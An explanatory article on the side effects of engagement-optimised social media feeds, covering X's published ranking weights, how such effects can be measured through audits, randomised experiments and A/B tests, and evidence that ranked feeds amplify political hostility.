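# Side effects of optimised objectives: what deployed AI systems cause outside their training target

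## What a training objective counts and what it leaves out

An AI system's training objective is the quantity its developers train or tune it to maximise. For most large social media feeds, that quantity combines predictions of engagement, meaning actions the platform can record, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and seconds of viewing. The choices that increase engagement can also have side effects, which are changes in outcomes the objective leaves out, such as how warmly people feel towards their political opponents, how content they are with their lives or, where the system places advertisements, who hears about a job. There is good evidence for some of these effects, but researchers have looked for others without finding them, and some have never been properly tested.

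### How an engagement-ranked feed works

X, formerly Twitter, provided an unusually detailed public example in August 2026, when it released its ranking code and the weights it gives different signals, as Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* relayed from TechCrunch. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code, traces what happens when a user opens the app. The system first collects a few thousand candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some that a retrieval model finds elsewhere. For each candidate, a ranking model then makes about sixty predictions about the user. These include the probability of a like, a reply, a copied link, a mute or a report, and estimates of quantities such as how many seconds the user will spend looking at the post. The system multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the results. It keeps fifty posts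 after scoring and shows the user thirty-five.

In symbols, with P for a probability and E for an expected amount:

score = w₁·P(like) + w₂·P(reply) + w₃·E[watch time] + …

Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, quote a similar leaked formula for TikTok, with terms for likes, comments, playing time and whether the user plays the video at all.

X's August weights included 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 0.004 for each second of viewing and −234 for a report. The weights multiply the predicted probability that a particular viewer will act, not the number of people who already have. Many readers therefore made a mistake when they divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are so rare that a small weight on them would never affect the order of posts.

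Suppose three posts compete for the top of one user's feed. The probabilities here are invented, the weights are X's.

| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | Seconds | P(report) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.01 | 5 | 0.00001 | 0.168 |
| A long explainer on pensions | 0.06 | 0.005 | 30 | 0.00001 | 0.173 |
| An insult aimed at one party's voters | 0.06 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.0003 | 0.250 |

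The insult ranks first because of its predicted replies. The user is thirty times as likely to report it as to report either of the other posts, and less than a third as likely to like it as to like the photo. If the reply weight were 1 instead of 5, the insult would fall to last place with a score of 0.050, and the pensions explainer would lead with 0.153. The formula has no term for hostility, but the reply weight determines how much hostility this user sees.

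According to Milli and her co-authors, employees usually choose these weights using A/B tests (randomised comparisons of two versions of the product), user surveys and their own judgement. Mistakes in these choices can take time to notice. When Facebook introduced emoji reactions, it gave each of them five times the weight of the ordinary thumbs-up, and internal evidence later linked the high weight on the angry face to more misinformation and toxicity. Weights also change over time. According to Mick's reading of the code in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, posted in early December 2026, the weight on a like had risen to 0.708, and the penalty for a predicted "not interested" had gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72.

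"Engagement-ranked" feeds are sorted mostly, but not entirely, by predicted engagement. X cuts the score of an author's second post to 62.5 percent so that one prolific account doesn't fill the screen, and it multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75. Other platforms add hundreds of adjustments, including classifiers for spam and misinformation.

### Why platforms rank this way

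Cunningham (2023) argues in *Ranking by Engagement* that platforms value engagement mainly as a means to retention, which they usually measure by the number of people who open the app each day. Companies often give teams engagement goals because engagement is easier to measure, but they would choose retention if they had to pick. Cunningham reports that in experiments, long-run daily use is typically 1 to 9 percent higher among users with engagement-ranked feeds than among users with chronological feeds, which show the newest posts first. Time spent is 10 to 99 percent higher.

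*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), written after a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, collects published figures on how chronological feeds affect use. When Facebook gave some users a semi-chronological feed in 2018, their time on the site had dropped 3 percent after ten days and was still dropping when the experiment ended. In a three-month trial in 2020, time spent fell by 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram. Twitter had kept a group of users on a chronological feed since 2016, and they saw about 38 percent fewer posts per day.

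These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the engagement terms, because the engagement-ranked side was the full production system, with all its quality filters and other terms, and the "chronological" side usually kept some of those filters. They also measure effects only on people reading the feed, not on those who post. Still, the differences are large, last for months or years, and go in the same direction on several platforms, so a company that sells attention would need a strong reason to give up engagement ranking.

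The same workshop paper distinguishes four levels at which a platform can be said to "maximise" something. The highest level is company goals, such as daily users or revenue. The second is team goals over six to twelve months, which staff measure against a group of users who never received the new features. The third is the metrics staff use to decide, after a test of a week or two, whether a change goes live. The lowest is the ranking score itself. An outcome that is absent from the score can still influence the system, because staff keep the weights that did well in the launch test. If a company rejects any change that increases harassment, harassment is part of its objective even if the ranking formula doesn't include it.

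### What counts as a side effect

Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on third parties an externality, and pollution is the usual example. Their standard remedies are a tax equal to the harm, after Arthur Pigou, or bargaining between the parties where property rights are clear, after Ronald Coase. *Rethinking Optimization* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2025) applies the concept to algorithms, defining an externality as an effect on people that the objective function does not reflect. Its example is a company that assigns time slots at the water cooler, which shortens waiting times but also reduces the conversations people used to have in the queue.

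*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its way. If the reward covers only the box, the robot will probably knock over the vase. The designer can add a penalty for knocking it over, but the room contains too many other things to list. An objective that covers one part of a large environment gives no value to the rest, so an optimiser will cause major damage elsewhere if doing so improves the task result even slightly.

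A definition for feeds and other deployed systems can follow the same lines. Call the rule by which the system picks what to show its policy, π. The policy's choices cause the target outcome Y, say replies, and they also cause some other outcome Z, say how a reader feels about the other party. Developers look for the policy that scores highest on an objective J, and J depends on Y and not on Z. The side effect on Z is then the difference

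E[Z under π] − E[Z under π₀]

where π₀ is a baseline, the alternative system one compares against. A chronological feed and no feed at all are both possible baselines and can give different answers, so the choice belongs to the design of any test.

How far Z moves depends partly on how closely it correlates with Y among the available options, and even a weak correlation is enough to move it. Cunningham models the attributes of posts as jointly normal, meaning they follow bell curves that may correlate with one another. Suppose hostility has a correlation of only 0.2 with predicted engagement, and the feed shows the top 1 percent of candidates by predicted engagement. Those posts average about 2.67 standard deviations above the mean in predicted engagement (a standard deviation is the usual spread between posts). Multiplying by 0.2 gives 0.53, so the posts shown are about half a standard deviation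 more hostile than the pool they came from. This calculation covers only what users see, while most of the dispute is over how seeing those posts affects them.

The definition is wider than the economist's because the person affected can be the user as well as a bystander. It also covers both good and bad effects. Amodei and his co-authors expected side effects to be negative on average, because the existing state of the world partly reflects what people want and a random disturbance is likely to spoil it. That argument is persuasive for an office where somebody chose where to put the vase, but less so for a feed, because nobody arranged the public's news habits or the order in which posts arrive to suit anyone. Good side effects do occur, at least in calculations. Milli and colleagues used about 70 million links shared on Facebook to calculate the weights that would best serve users' own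 considered preferences. Those weights also reduced misinformation and favoured better websites, neither of which was part of the researchers' definition of user value.

### Four cases that look alike

In the worked example, the system ranks the insult first because it draws replies. If the reader also ends the day thinking worse of that party's voters, that change of opinion is a side effect, provided the insult would have drawn the same replies without it. The broken vase is a side effect by the same test, because the robot gains from taking the short route and would gain just as much if the vase didn't break.

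People who think worse of the other side may reply more the next day. If so, the policy changes opinion (Z), which in turn raises the number of replies (Y), and a system that optimises over a long enough period can learn to produce Z because it raises Y. Z is still missing from the objective, so readers can't tell from the formula whether Z is an ordinary side effect or a means of raising Y. The difference matters because a better optimiser has a standing incentive to enlarge an effect that brings in replies, whereas it may enlarge or shrink an ordinary side effect, depending on what happens to accompany the target.

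In a proxy failure, the target is a poor measure of what the designers wanted. YouTube used to rank videos to maximise clicks, which led to misleading titles and, in the company's own example from 2012, cleavage thumbnails. That year it switched to a combination of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run. In a similar case, Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer penalties for low-quality content. After a month they were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active, so clickbait had been bad for Facebook as well as for its users.

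A profit-seeking company will tend to fix its proxy failures, but it has no such reason to fix its side effects. Cunningham separates low-quality content (scams, misleading headlines) from what he calls sensitive content (abuse, nudity, hyper-partisan politics). Both kinds attract engagement, but demoting low-quality content usually helps retention, while demoting sensitive content often hurts it. His evidence on the second point is weaker, and his summary table lists the correlation between sensitivity and retention as zero rather than positive. Whether the correlation is zero or positive, a platform that improved its measure of what keeps people coming back would have no commercial reason to show less abuse. Platforms do spend money on limiting such content, which Cunningham attributes to conscience and to pressure from advertisers, app stores, regulators and the press.

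Deliberate misuse is a separate case because somebody outside the company intends the result. In 2019 an internal Facebook analysis found that administrators abroad, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for Christians, African Americans and Native Americans. They mainly reposted material that had already drawn high engagement. The ranking formula made this profitable, so the misuse exploited a proxy failure, but a platform can also act directly against the accounts.

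### One structure behind many harms?

In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) tries to explain a long list of harms with a single structure, a systematic mismatch between what algorithms optimise (predicting observable behaviour) and the human goals those predictions should serve. Lerman calls this misalignment "functional" because the systems work as designed.

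The account has three mechanisms. First, recorded behaviour over-represents fast, emotional reactions (System 1) compared with reflective judgement (System 2), and fast reactions are easier to predict, so a system that learns from behaviour learns mostly from them. Second, what the system shows people affects what they do, which becomes its new training data, and small early differences grow. Third, across millions of users, these loops produce collective outcomes such as polarization. Lerman applies the scheme to political hostility, to distress and eating disorders among adolescents, and to MusicLab, an experiment in which a website ranked unknown songs by earlier downloads. Songs that happened to get early downloads went on to get more, so different songs became hits in otherwise identical copies of the site.

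If engagement is a biased measure of what people want, predicting it more accurately will not remove the bias, and no data is needed to show this. The rest of the argument comes from a position paper that reports no new experiment and relies on uneven evidence from other work. MusicLab was an experiment, but its ranking only counted downloads, with no personal predictions and no training. Lerman grants that the causal effect of social media on adolescent mental health "remain[s] debated" and cites reviews that found associations, but still proposes a mechanism. On politics, Lerman identifies algorithmic amplification of hostility between groups as the cause and treats misinformation and echo chambers as symptoms, but the paper does not test whether the causation runs the other way.

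Lerman's scheme also has a conceptual problem, because it treats proxy failures and side effects as one category. A feed that served people's reflective wishes might still polarize them, since some people may want, even on reflection, the partisan material that worries others. Cunningham found that users, when platforms ask them, often express fairly positive attitudes towards content the platform considers sensitive, and rate misinformation as "informative".

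If engagement ranking is the common cause, replacing it should ease both polarization and distress. Lerman proposes experiments to test this but runs none. Cunningham and colleagues had already reported in a workshop paper that ranking changes can alter how often users say they experience things like harassment, but seldom change polarization or well-being enough for a typical experiment to measure. That counts against the theory, though perhaps not heavily, because a launch test lasts only a week or two and attitudes may take longer to change.

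## How to test whether a system causes an effect it was not trained for

*Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (Vendrov and Nixon, 2019) listed addiction, harm to relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and political radicalisation among the side effects of recommender systems, the software that picks what feeds and video sites show each user. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, checked the four links it gave as support. Two led to news articles and one to a study of what users believed about Facebook's algorithm. The fourth led to a paper on phones and cognitive capacity, and Shah asked why anyone should blame recommenders for a problem that email could also explain.

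Shah did not claim that recommenders were harmless. In a related discussion in 2021, Shah expressed distrust of armchair reasoning about technology that billions of people use, and recommended the normal methods, such as randomised trials and observational studies. One of the two authors agreed that the evidence was "quite weak and speculative", and in October 2021 they added a note to the post conceding the point.

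"The feed radicalises people" combines three claims that need different evidence. The exposure claim is that optimising for engagement changes what people see. The response claim is that seeing this material changes an outcome such as affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and the other. The objective claim is that the effect grows or shrinks when the company changes what it optimises. If any of these is false, the outcome may still be bad, but it isn't a side effect of the objective.

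A feed's effect on attitudes is roughly its effect on which posts people see multiplied by the effect of those posts on readers. In Cunningham's model, selecting posts by engagement made them about 0.53 standard deviations (sd) more hostile than the pool they came from. If reading posts a full sd more hostile raised a reader's affective polarization by 0.05 sd (an invented figure), the whole effect would be 0.53 × 0.05, or about 0.03 sd. A large change in the feed can therefore produce a change in attitudes that most experiments are too small to detect.

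### Testing what people see

Outsiders usually test the exposure claim with automated accounts (sock puppets). Older ones follow a script, but in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) let a language model make the decisions. They ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days from the US election of November 2024. Each account acted out one of 14 personas, built from census data and a Pew Research typology of political views, and decided post by post whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or move on. Every account browsed both the engagement-ranked and the chronological feed, so the team could compare the amount of toxic or partisan material in each.

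The team also changed the age, gender or location on some profiles while keeping the persona's behaviour the same. If M is the share of toxic posts an account sees, b its behaviour and s the age on its profile, this design estimates

E[M | s₁, b] − E[M | s₀, b]

This comparison can't be made with real users, because 25-year-olds and 55-year-olds also click on different things. Morosini and colleagues argue that any bias in the language model cancels out when they compare accounts with the same persona. That argument holds when only the profile changes, but the comparison between the two feeds still depends on whether the accounts click as people would. Bots also can't test the claim about how users respond, because they have no attitudes to change.

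Audits with test accounts also go out of date. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) repeated audits that were up to three and a half years old, which took them about nine person-months. They ran accounts in pairs. Both accounts scrolled through 250 videos in each of four sessions, and one also did something extra, such as liking certain videos or watching them for longer. A pair that behaved identically showed how much two feeds differ by chance. One of the original studies had found that following an account influenced later recommendations most, but in 2025 watch time mattered most. This comparison is uncertain, because data the team obtained from TikTok under privacy law suggested that the recommender had ignored some of the bots' likes and follows, and a different choice of metric could produce completely different findings.

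The recommendation data that some platforms publish may leave out personalisation. *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2022) describes two studies of YouTube with conflicting results. In one, bots that followed recommendations could move from one group of right-wing channels to a more extreme group. In the other, data from YouTube's public interface indicated that recommendations mostly led towards moderate channels. But that interface returns what YouTube would recommend to an anonymous viewer with no history, while the concern is about what happens to viewers who have a history.

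Volunteers can supply real histories by requesting their records from the platform and donating them, or by installing a browser logger. Their behaviour is authentic, but researchers can't vary anything, and people drifting towards extremism may be the least willing to share. *Patterns, Models, and Challenges in Online Social Media* (2025) adds that browser panels cover phone use poorly.

The best evidence on exposure comes from long-term holdout groups, which are random sets of users who never receive a feature. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) used one such group, the users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016, to measure how much more often the ranked feed showed political tweets. The group included nearly two million daily active accounts. This kind of comparison needs no volunteers or simulated behaviour. However,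 the study measured only what people saw, not what they thought. Holdout groups also lose members over the years, and if the two feeds drive away different people, the remaining users are no longer comparable.

### Testing what it does to them

Comparing populations is an easy way to look for an effect, but it provides weak evidence. One study that Knott and colleagues review found that polarization in the United States between 1996 and 2016 rose most among people over 65, who used social media least. That makes social media unlikely to be the main cause, but it doesn't rule out a contribution, because older people may trust what they read online more than younger people do.

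Researchers outside a platform can run a randomised experiment with a browser extension. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) built one that intercepted the 30 to 50 posts that Facebook, Reddit or X was about to show and sent them to the team's server, which could reorder, delete or add posts. From September 2024 to February 2025, the team randomly assigned participants to one of five alternative rankings or to the platform's own. Together, the alternatives lowered affective polarisation by about 0.03 standard deviations.

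The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people scroll on their phones, so participants probably received a diluted treatment. Many also dropped out. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 entered the analysis, and the three successive surveys drew 16,823, 5,700 and 3,739 responses. Stray and colleagues found no significant differences between the people who left and those who stayed on the characteristics they measured, but the groups may have differed in other ways.

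Platforms can do much better on sample size, realism and dropout by running A/B tests, which need no volunteers and work on phones. These tests are weaker at measuring attitudes and well-being, because platforms record clicks and comments. A fall in angry comments may mean that people are less angry or that they have stopped commenting. To find out how users feel, the company has to survey them, and few respond.

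Researchers can also pay a random half of their volunteers to deactivate their accounts for a few weeks. This doesn't require the platform's help, and the large change in exposure makes an effect easier to detect. But deactivation removes friends' news, private groups and advertisements along with the ranking, and volunteers spend some of the time saved on other apps or television. In their review *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) warn against treating "social media" and "recommender systems" as synonyms, because a platform's effects depend on many design decisions besides selection. A payment experiment therefore estimates the effect of the whole platform, and only on people willing to leave it for the amount offered.

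### Testing whether the objective is responsible

To test whether the objective causes an effect, a company would change the objective and keep everything else the same. X could randomly assign users to feeds that give replies a weight of 5, 3 or 1, keep the candidate posts and filters the same, and survey the users after some months. If optimising for replies causes hostility, hostility should fall as the weight falls. If it doesn't fall, the cause is probably something else, perhaps the accounts people choose to follow.

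Swapping one whole feed for another doesn't isolate the effect of the objective, and neither does reordering a feed with a browser extension. Extensions rearrange posts that the platform has already chosen for engagement, so experiments with them can show that ranking affects attitudes, but not that optimising for engagement caused the original level of hostility. This distinction matters most for stronger claims, such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell's claim that algorithms learn to modify their users, because an ordinary change in content could shift attitudes in the same way.

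Companies already test ranking weights, but they rarely publish what they find about outcomes other than use of the product.

### The baseline changes the answer

The choice of baseline can change both the size and direction of a measured side effect. In the comments under Vendrov and Nixon's post, an engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender argued that such systems were aligned with users in at least a basic sense, because people would surely prefer the systems' recommendations to a random selection. Another reader replied that YouTube's recommendations made them spend more time on the site than they wanted, and suggested comparing the system with having no recommendations at all. Both could be right, because a recommender could serve users better than a random selection but worse than no recommendations.

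*Lecture II* (2024), a lecture on how platforms distribute attention, makes a similar point about "amplification", which presupposes a baseline that is hard to define. The usual baseline, a chronological feed, isn't neutral. In the model used by *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), it makes an account's visibility strictly proportional to how much the account posts. Suppose a user follows two accounts, one that posts twenty times a day and one that posts twice. The quiet account fills 9 percent of the chronological feed. A ranked feed that gave each account half the space would treat them equally, but measured against the chronological feed it would "amplify" the quiet one 5.5 times. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compared Twitter users' chronological and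 ranked timelines and found the chronological one vulnerable to a kind of spam that the ranked one kept out.

On X, only the ranked feed shows posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so a difference between it and the chronological feed reflects where the posts came from as well as their order. The chronological feed is still the right baseline for a government that wants to know what would happen if it required platforms to offer one. A company choosing between two sets of ranking weights should compare each with its current system, and a parent deciding whether a child should have a phone should compare the feed with no feed.

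### Effects that leak or take time

An ordinary A/B test assumes that treating one user does not affect the others. Statisticians call such effects interference. Min, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing*, measured interference on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, by running two parallel tests of a change meant to encourage people to share videos. Sharing rose by 7.8 percent in the test that randomised individual users. For the other test, the team divided about 370 million users into 73,340 clusters of people who interact with one another and randomised whole clusters, and sharing rose by 26.6 percent.

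The first test missed most of the effect because about half of the treated users' shares within the experiment went to people in the control group, who then shared more. Under cluster randomisation, about 90 percent stayed within the treatment group. Sharing is social by nature, so the bias may well be smaller when measuring political attitudes, though people also talk to their friends about politics.

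Interference can also occur through training data, because both algorithms in a test usually learn from the same user behaviour data. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, analysed a test that promoted recently published content in randomly chosen countries. Control countries engaged more with the promoted content if their past viewing had overlapped more with that of the treated countries, even though their algorithm had not changed. Such interference normally shrinks the measured difference. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) argues the same about its own experiment, and adds that the interference was probably small because only 10 percent of users received the treatment.

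Data shared between the two arms of an A/B test can reverse the result. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) proves this for a simple model in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses among options whose value it has to learn. A "greedy" algorithm always picks whatever has done best so far, so on its own it often settles permanently on a poor option. In an A/B test against an algorithm that experiments, it learns from the other's experiments without bearing the losses that experimenting brings, and so appears to be the better algorithm. If a company gives more traffic to the apparent winner and overall results get worse, it should suspect this kind of reversal.

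Even an unbiased test on individual users can miss effects on a whole society. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* gives three reasons to expect a larger effect than its browser extension produced if a platform adopted the rankings for everyone. The change would reach phones, less polarised users would share less polarising material with their friends, and politicians and journalists would adapt what they post. All three are plausible, but the same argument could excuse any null result, so it needs its own test that randomises clusters of users or whole countries.

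Trials can also be too short. According to Stray and colleagues, users take about three months to adjust to a change in a platform, far longer than a typical launch test. When Facebook relaxed its penalties on low-quality content, the effect on activity changed sign between the first month and the second year. Most trials also take the feed away from people who have used it for years. If a decade of use has made someone despise the other party, six weeks without the feed may not reverse that, so a null result from such a trial is weak evidence about the effects of long-term use.

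### How many people a test needs

A test's power is the probability that it detects an effect that really exists. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − r²) / d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 percent significance level, and 0.84 to 80 percent power. The correlation r is between each person's answers before the experiment and after it. Someone who disliked the other party in the baseline survey will probably dislike it in the final one too, and subtracting this predictable part leaves less noise. Without a baseline survey, r is zero.

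| Effect to detect | Baseline survey | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 sd | none | 1,090 |
| 0.03 sd | none | 17,400 |
| 0.03 sd | r = 0.8 | 6,300 |

Detecting an effect a quarter of the size requires sixteen times as many people. Adjusting for the baseline survey reduces that number by almost two thirds, if people's earlier and later answers correlate at r = 0.8. Platforms make similar adjustments using records of past behaviour. In one of their analyses of user retention, Min and colleagues removed 94 percent of the variance this way.

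Stray and colleagues had between 1,312 and 1,444 people on each alternative ranking and 2,729 in the control group. Even with r = 0.8 and no dropouts, comparing one ranking with the control group would have 80 percent power only for effects of about 0.055 sd or more. The two rankings with significant effects on polarization had estimates a little above 0.04 sd. When power is low, estimates that reach significance are usually exaggerated by chance, so the true effects may well be smaller. Pooling all five rankings, as the team had planned in advance, gives a more reliable estimate. More participants would have been expensive. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024), the Center for Human-Compatible AI's call for entries, put the cost of recruiting and paying enough people to test one ranking at about $50,000.

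Testing for spillovers takes even more people, because members of a cluster resemble one another and each extra person adds less information. If a platform surveys ten people per cluster and their attitudes correlate at 0.05, it needs 1.45 times as many respondents. To detect an effect of 0.03 sd without a baseline survey, each group then needs about 25,300 people in 2,530 clusters. Kuaishou has many times that number of clusters. An outside team might be able to afford the survey, but it cannot change the feed for entire clusters.

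Researchers rarely know in advance which side effect to look for, so they tend to measure several outcomes, which raises the risk of a false positive. If they test ten independent outcomes and the system affects none of them, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5 percent level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. A simple correction divides the threshold by ten, to 0.5 percent. Detecting an effect of 0.03 sd then takes about 29,600 people per group instead of 17,400.

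Stray and colleagues registered ten outcomes before the experiment and found significant effects on three. If the outcomes were independent, chance alone would produce three or more only about 1 percent of the time, so at least some of the effects are probably real. Registration shows readers how many outcomes the researchers tested, though it doesn't prevent false positives. Splitting a sample into subgroups also makes false positives more likely. In the X audit, changing the age, gender or location on a profile made almost no difference on average, but Morosini and colleagues found about twice as many significant effects for individual personas as chance would predict. Around half of those are presumably false positives, and researchers can't identify which ones from the data.

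### Who can run these tests

Knott and colleagues concluded that companies' internal experiments provide much better information than any outside method, and spent a year trying to persuade platforms to run such experiments jointly with outsiders. They had just secured a pilot involving Twitter when Elon Musk's takeover was announced.

The European Union's Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these platforms to assess, at least once a year, the "systemic risks" that their services create, including risks to elections and public debate, to minors and to people's mental well-being. They must consider how the design of their recommender systems contributes to these risks. This makes side effects a legal concern even when the ranking formula doesn't include them, but each company assesses itself, and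 the law doesn't require it to run an experiment.

Article 37 adds a yearly independent audit, which the platform pays for. The auditor checks whether the platform has met its obligations, and a platform can meet them even if no one has established how its feed affects users.

Article 40 is the most useful of the three for researchers. It gives those who qualify access to data that is already public on the platform, such as posts and their view counts, which can help with the exposure claim. Since the detailed rules took effect in October 2025, researchers have also been able to apply to a national regulator for internal data. The regulator checks their independence, their data security and the project's relevance to systemic risks. If the regulator approves the request, the platform must provide the data, although it can ask for changes to protect security or trade secrets. The rules give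 A/B test results as an example of what researchers can request.

A researcher in 2026 can ask for the results of an experiment that a platform has already run, but can't order a new one. If the platform never surveyed participants about their attitudes, the data will support conclusions only about exposure and behaviour. For everything else, outside researchers still depend on browser extensions, payments to participants and test accounts. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of how TikTok profiles minors for advertising, notes that such audits have concentrated on a few platforms, on Western countries, especially the United States, and on English. They are also hard to repeat, which matters for enforcement because a regulator that orders a change to a feed needs a comparable second audit to see whether the change worked.

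## What else a feed selects for when it ranks by engagement

A feed like X's shows only about one in a hundred candidate posts, so any property that correlates with predicted engagement, even weakly, will be more common among the posts it shows than among the candidates.

### The arithmetic of selection

In Cunningham's bell-curve model, if hostility has a correlation of ρ with predicted engagement, posts that are one sd above average in predicted engagement are, on average, ρ sd above average in hostility. Averaging over all the posts that make the cut gives

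shift in hostility (in sd) = ρ × i

where i, the selection intensity, is the average predicted engagement of the posts shown, in sd above the average candidate. The term comes from animal breeding, where choosing cows for milk yield also changes whatever traits go with milk yield. If the feed shows the top share p of candidates and the cut-off is c, then i = φ(c)/p, where φ(c) is the height of the bell curve at the cut-off. For the top 1 percent, c is 2.33, φ(c) is 0.0267 and i is 2.67.

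Suppose the correlation between predicted engagement and hostility is only 0.1, so that predicted engagement accounts for 1 percent of the variation in hostility. Average hostility is still 0.27 standard deviations higher in the feed than among the candidate posts. The change is more noticeable among the most hostile posts. Those more than 2 standard deviations above the mean make up about 2.3 percent of the candidates and 4.1 percent of the feed, so someone who reads 200 posts a day sees about eight of them instead of four or five.

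| Correlation with predicted engagement | Share of candidates shown | Shift in average hostility | Posts more than 2 sd above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 0 | 2.3% |
| 0.1 | top 10% | 0.18 sd | 3.3% |
| 0.1 | top 1% | 0.27 sd | 4.1% |
| 0.1 | top 0.1% | 0.34 sd | 4.7% |
| 0.2 | top 1% | 0.53 sd | 6.8% |
| −0.1 | top 1% | −0.27 sd | 1.1% |

Doubling the correlation between engagement and incivility changes the feed far more than making the selection ten times stricter, so the choice of score matters more than the number of candidates. The correlation can also be negative, and then ranking by engagement makes the feed more civil than the pool it draws from.

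Most real posts contain no hostility and a few contain a lot, so hostility doesn't follow a bell curve. Its relationship with engagement also may not be linear at the extremes. The formula is a guide to the likely size of the effect, but someone still has to measure whether hostility and engagement are positively correlated in a real feed.

### What Twitter's ranking added

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* provides the most direct measurement for hostility. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets in their ranked feed while an overlay hid the page. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in a shuffled order. Many took part more than once, which produced 1,730 pairs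 of feeds.

In the ranked feeds, 11.6 percent of tweets expressed anger or hostility towards the opposing political side, compared with 8.5 percent in the chronological feeds. Tweets in the ranked feeds also expressed more anger overall (0.47 sd), especially political tweets (0.75 sd), but about the same amount of happiness. Readers reported feeling angrier (0.27 sd) but also a little happier (0.12 sd), and said the ranked tweets made them feel worse about the other side (0.17 sd). That last figure measures reactions to single tweets just after reading them, so it doesn't show whether attitudes shift for longer.

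These standard deviations measure the spread between users' average feeds, not between individual tweets, so they aren't comparable with the shifts in the table above. We can roughly convert the percentages instead, if we assume that hostility follows a bell curve across tweets and that readers call a tweet hostile once it passes some threshold. The rise from 8.5 to 11.6 percent then corresponds to a shift of about 0.18 sd. If Twitter showed the top 1 percent of candidate tweets, even a weak correlation between hostility and ranking score, about 0.07, would be enough to produce that shift.

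The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, and the significant results remained significant after a correction for testing 26 outcomes. The pattern was similar when GPT-4, rather than the readers, labelled the tweets. The sample gives less reason for confidence, because it came from a crowd-working site, 53 percent of it was under 35, and 56 percent identified as Democrats, compared with 43 percent of Twitter users in a national survey. The audit also recorded each feed at a single moment, and the platform has changed its ranking several times since.

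### Do users simply choose it?

Perhaps the feed shows hostile posts because people like them. The possibility that viewers already want extreme content has also weakened the claim that YouTube's recommendations pull them towards extreme channels. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* cites studies in which viewers often reached such channels through subscriptions and links on other sites.

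Comparing the ranked feed with a chronological one answers part of the objection, because the chronological feed already contains any anger a person chose by following angry accounts. But the comparison doesn't show which of an account's posts a person wants to see. Someone may follow a columnist for the furious posts and put up with the ones about gardening, and Twitter gave that person no way to indicate this except by engaging. The researchers therefore asked, for every tweet, whether the participant wanted to be shown tweets like it, and scored the answers 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no.

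Over all tweets, the ranked feed did slightly better, averaging 0.53 against 0.51. On political tweets it did worse, averaging 0.47 against 0.52. So engagement ranking picked political tweets that people wanted less than the ones they would have seen without it, which is hard to explain if the ranking only served their wishes. The gap is small, though, and participants still said yes to political tweets in the ranked feed much more often than no.

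The researchers then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the person most wanted to see. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement-ranked feed. But nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement-ranked feed, and tweets from the other side were rarer. The two feeds also did not differ significantly in how they made readers feel about either side.

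The objection is therefore about half right. People do not ask for the extra attacks on themselves and their friends, but they are content to keep the attacks on their opponents. A variant that broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility removed much of the hostile material without showing people more of their own side. There must have been many ties, since participants could only answer yes, no or indifferent. All of this analysis was exploratory. There were only twenty tweets to choose from, and Twitter had picked half of them for engagement, so there may have been few polite tweets from opponents to promote.

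Asking people about one tweet at a time may also miss some of what they want. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) distinguished posts that draw engagement from posts that an ideal feed should prioritise, and they judged a feed as a whole, weighing its balance of perspectives. A reader could want some opposing views in a feed and still say no to each example. People may also tell survey researchers that they want a more high-minded feed than they would enjoy.

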